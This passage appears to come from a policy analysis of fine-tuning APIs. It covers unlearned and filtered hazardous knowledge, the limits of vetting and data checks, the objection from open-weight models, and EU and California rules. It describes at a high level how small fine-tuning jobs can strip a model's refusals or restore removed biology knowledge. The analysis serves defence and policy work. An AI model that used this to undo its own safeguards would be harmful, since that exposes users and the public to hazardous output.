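| Microsoft | MAI models, by licence | Companies in Frontier Company engagements, at first | December 2026 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 8B Instruct | Customers accepted for the preview | June 2026 |

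### Removed knowledge in models that customers can tune

In 2024 Doshi and Stickland knew of no deployed system that used the unlearning methods RMU or LLMU, and the lists of tunable models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta still don't identify any model as unlearned. However, a provider could use unlearning without announcing it.

OpenAI has said that it filtered some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of GPT-4o's pretraining data, and that it reused the filter for gpt-oss. Customers have been able to tune both models, so some services do let people tune a model from which the provider tried to withhold hazardous knowledge.

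We can't tell from these cases whether unlearned knowledge would come back in a commercial service, because filtering isn't unlearning. OpenAI also hasn't published how much of the subject these models learned despite the filter. Refusals were the main safeguard on whatever they did learn.

### What each restriction prevents

If a provider allows no tuning, customers can't cause either failure in its models. But honest customers can't tune them either, and some will move to an open-weight model. The phone company could tune one on its own machines, where no outside provider would test the result or filter its replies. Its subscribers might then get a less safe assistant than the closed provider would have given them.

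Letting customers tune only older models limits the harm an attacker can do, because an old model without refusals can output only what it learned in training, including any removed knowledge that returns. This protects the phone company much less. A model can send a subscriber something abusive without recent knowledge of virology, and Qi and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5 Turbo show how easily fine-tuning can remove an old model's refusals.

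Vetting helps screen out customers with bad intent. It should work reasonably well against someone who opens an account with a stolen card, and less well against an employee of an approved company. But a customer can also weaken refusals or restore removed knowledge without meaning to. The phone company would pass any sensible vetting, and its billing file could still have either effect, so a provider that vets its customers still has to test their models.

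Vetting also affects how a provider should interpret its other checks. In the earlier example of 10 harmful jobs among 10,000, about 8% of the data check's flags were correct. If vetting keeps out nine of the ten attackers, the check still flags about 100 honest jobs but catches only 0.9 harmful ones on average, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. The service is safer, but rejecting every flagged job is harder to justify. A provider that knows its customers can ask them about their data instead.

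Vetting is most useful where a customer has a good reason to want what the provider removed. A vetted virology lab could tune a version of the model that still has the virology knowledge, while other customers tune the version without it. The provider would then need to keep the two versions separate and monitor the lab's more strictly.

### The objection from open-weight models

An attacker doesn't need a fine-tuning API, because anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and train away its refusals. No provider screens the training data, tests the result or can close the attacker's account. On this view, restrictions on closed models inconvenience honest customers and barely slow down attackers.

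The usual reply is that closed models are more capable, so an attacker gains more from one without safeguards. Wallace and colleagues' comparison of gpt-oss with o3 supports this for 2025. An o3 without refusals would probably have been more useful to an attacker than the best-tuned gpt-oss.

But the reply applies only to closed models that are still ahead of open ones, and the closed models that customers can freely tune are mostly old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and open models have since overtaken it, so an attacker now has little reason to tune it under a provider's supervision. The argument for restriction is much stronger for a model such as MAI Code 2, which Microsoft says has 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality, and stronger still for the most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

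A provider could make this a rule. Before opening a model to tuning, it would compare a maximally trained copy with the best current open models, much as Wallace and colleagues did, and allow general access only if the copy offered an attacker little new.

The objection doesn't apply to accidental damage. The existence of open models doesn't make it more acceptable for a provider to give the phone company an assistant that has lost its refusals without anyone noticing.

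### Laws and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggests that a customer who tunes such a model becomes a provider too if the tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The customer's duties then cover only the modification.

Hardly any customer's job will come close to the one-third threshold. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third is 5 trillion, assuming each token takes the same computing power. That is 20,000 times the 250 million tokens that restored most unlearned biology knowledge in the October 2026 experiments, and the phone company's job is less than a hundredth the size of those 250 million tokens. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who has effectively built a new model, but it can't be used to tell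 whether a job has damaged a safeguard, because ten examples can be enough to do that.

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the computing power a developer uses to fine-tune an earlier model counts towards the total that brings a model under the law. SB 53 has no separate rule for fine-tuning jobs that customers run through an API. Neither the European guidelines nor SB 53 lists which models a provider may let customers fine-tune, or requires a specific test after each job to check whether removed knowledge has returned.
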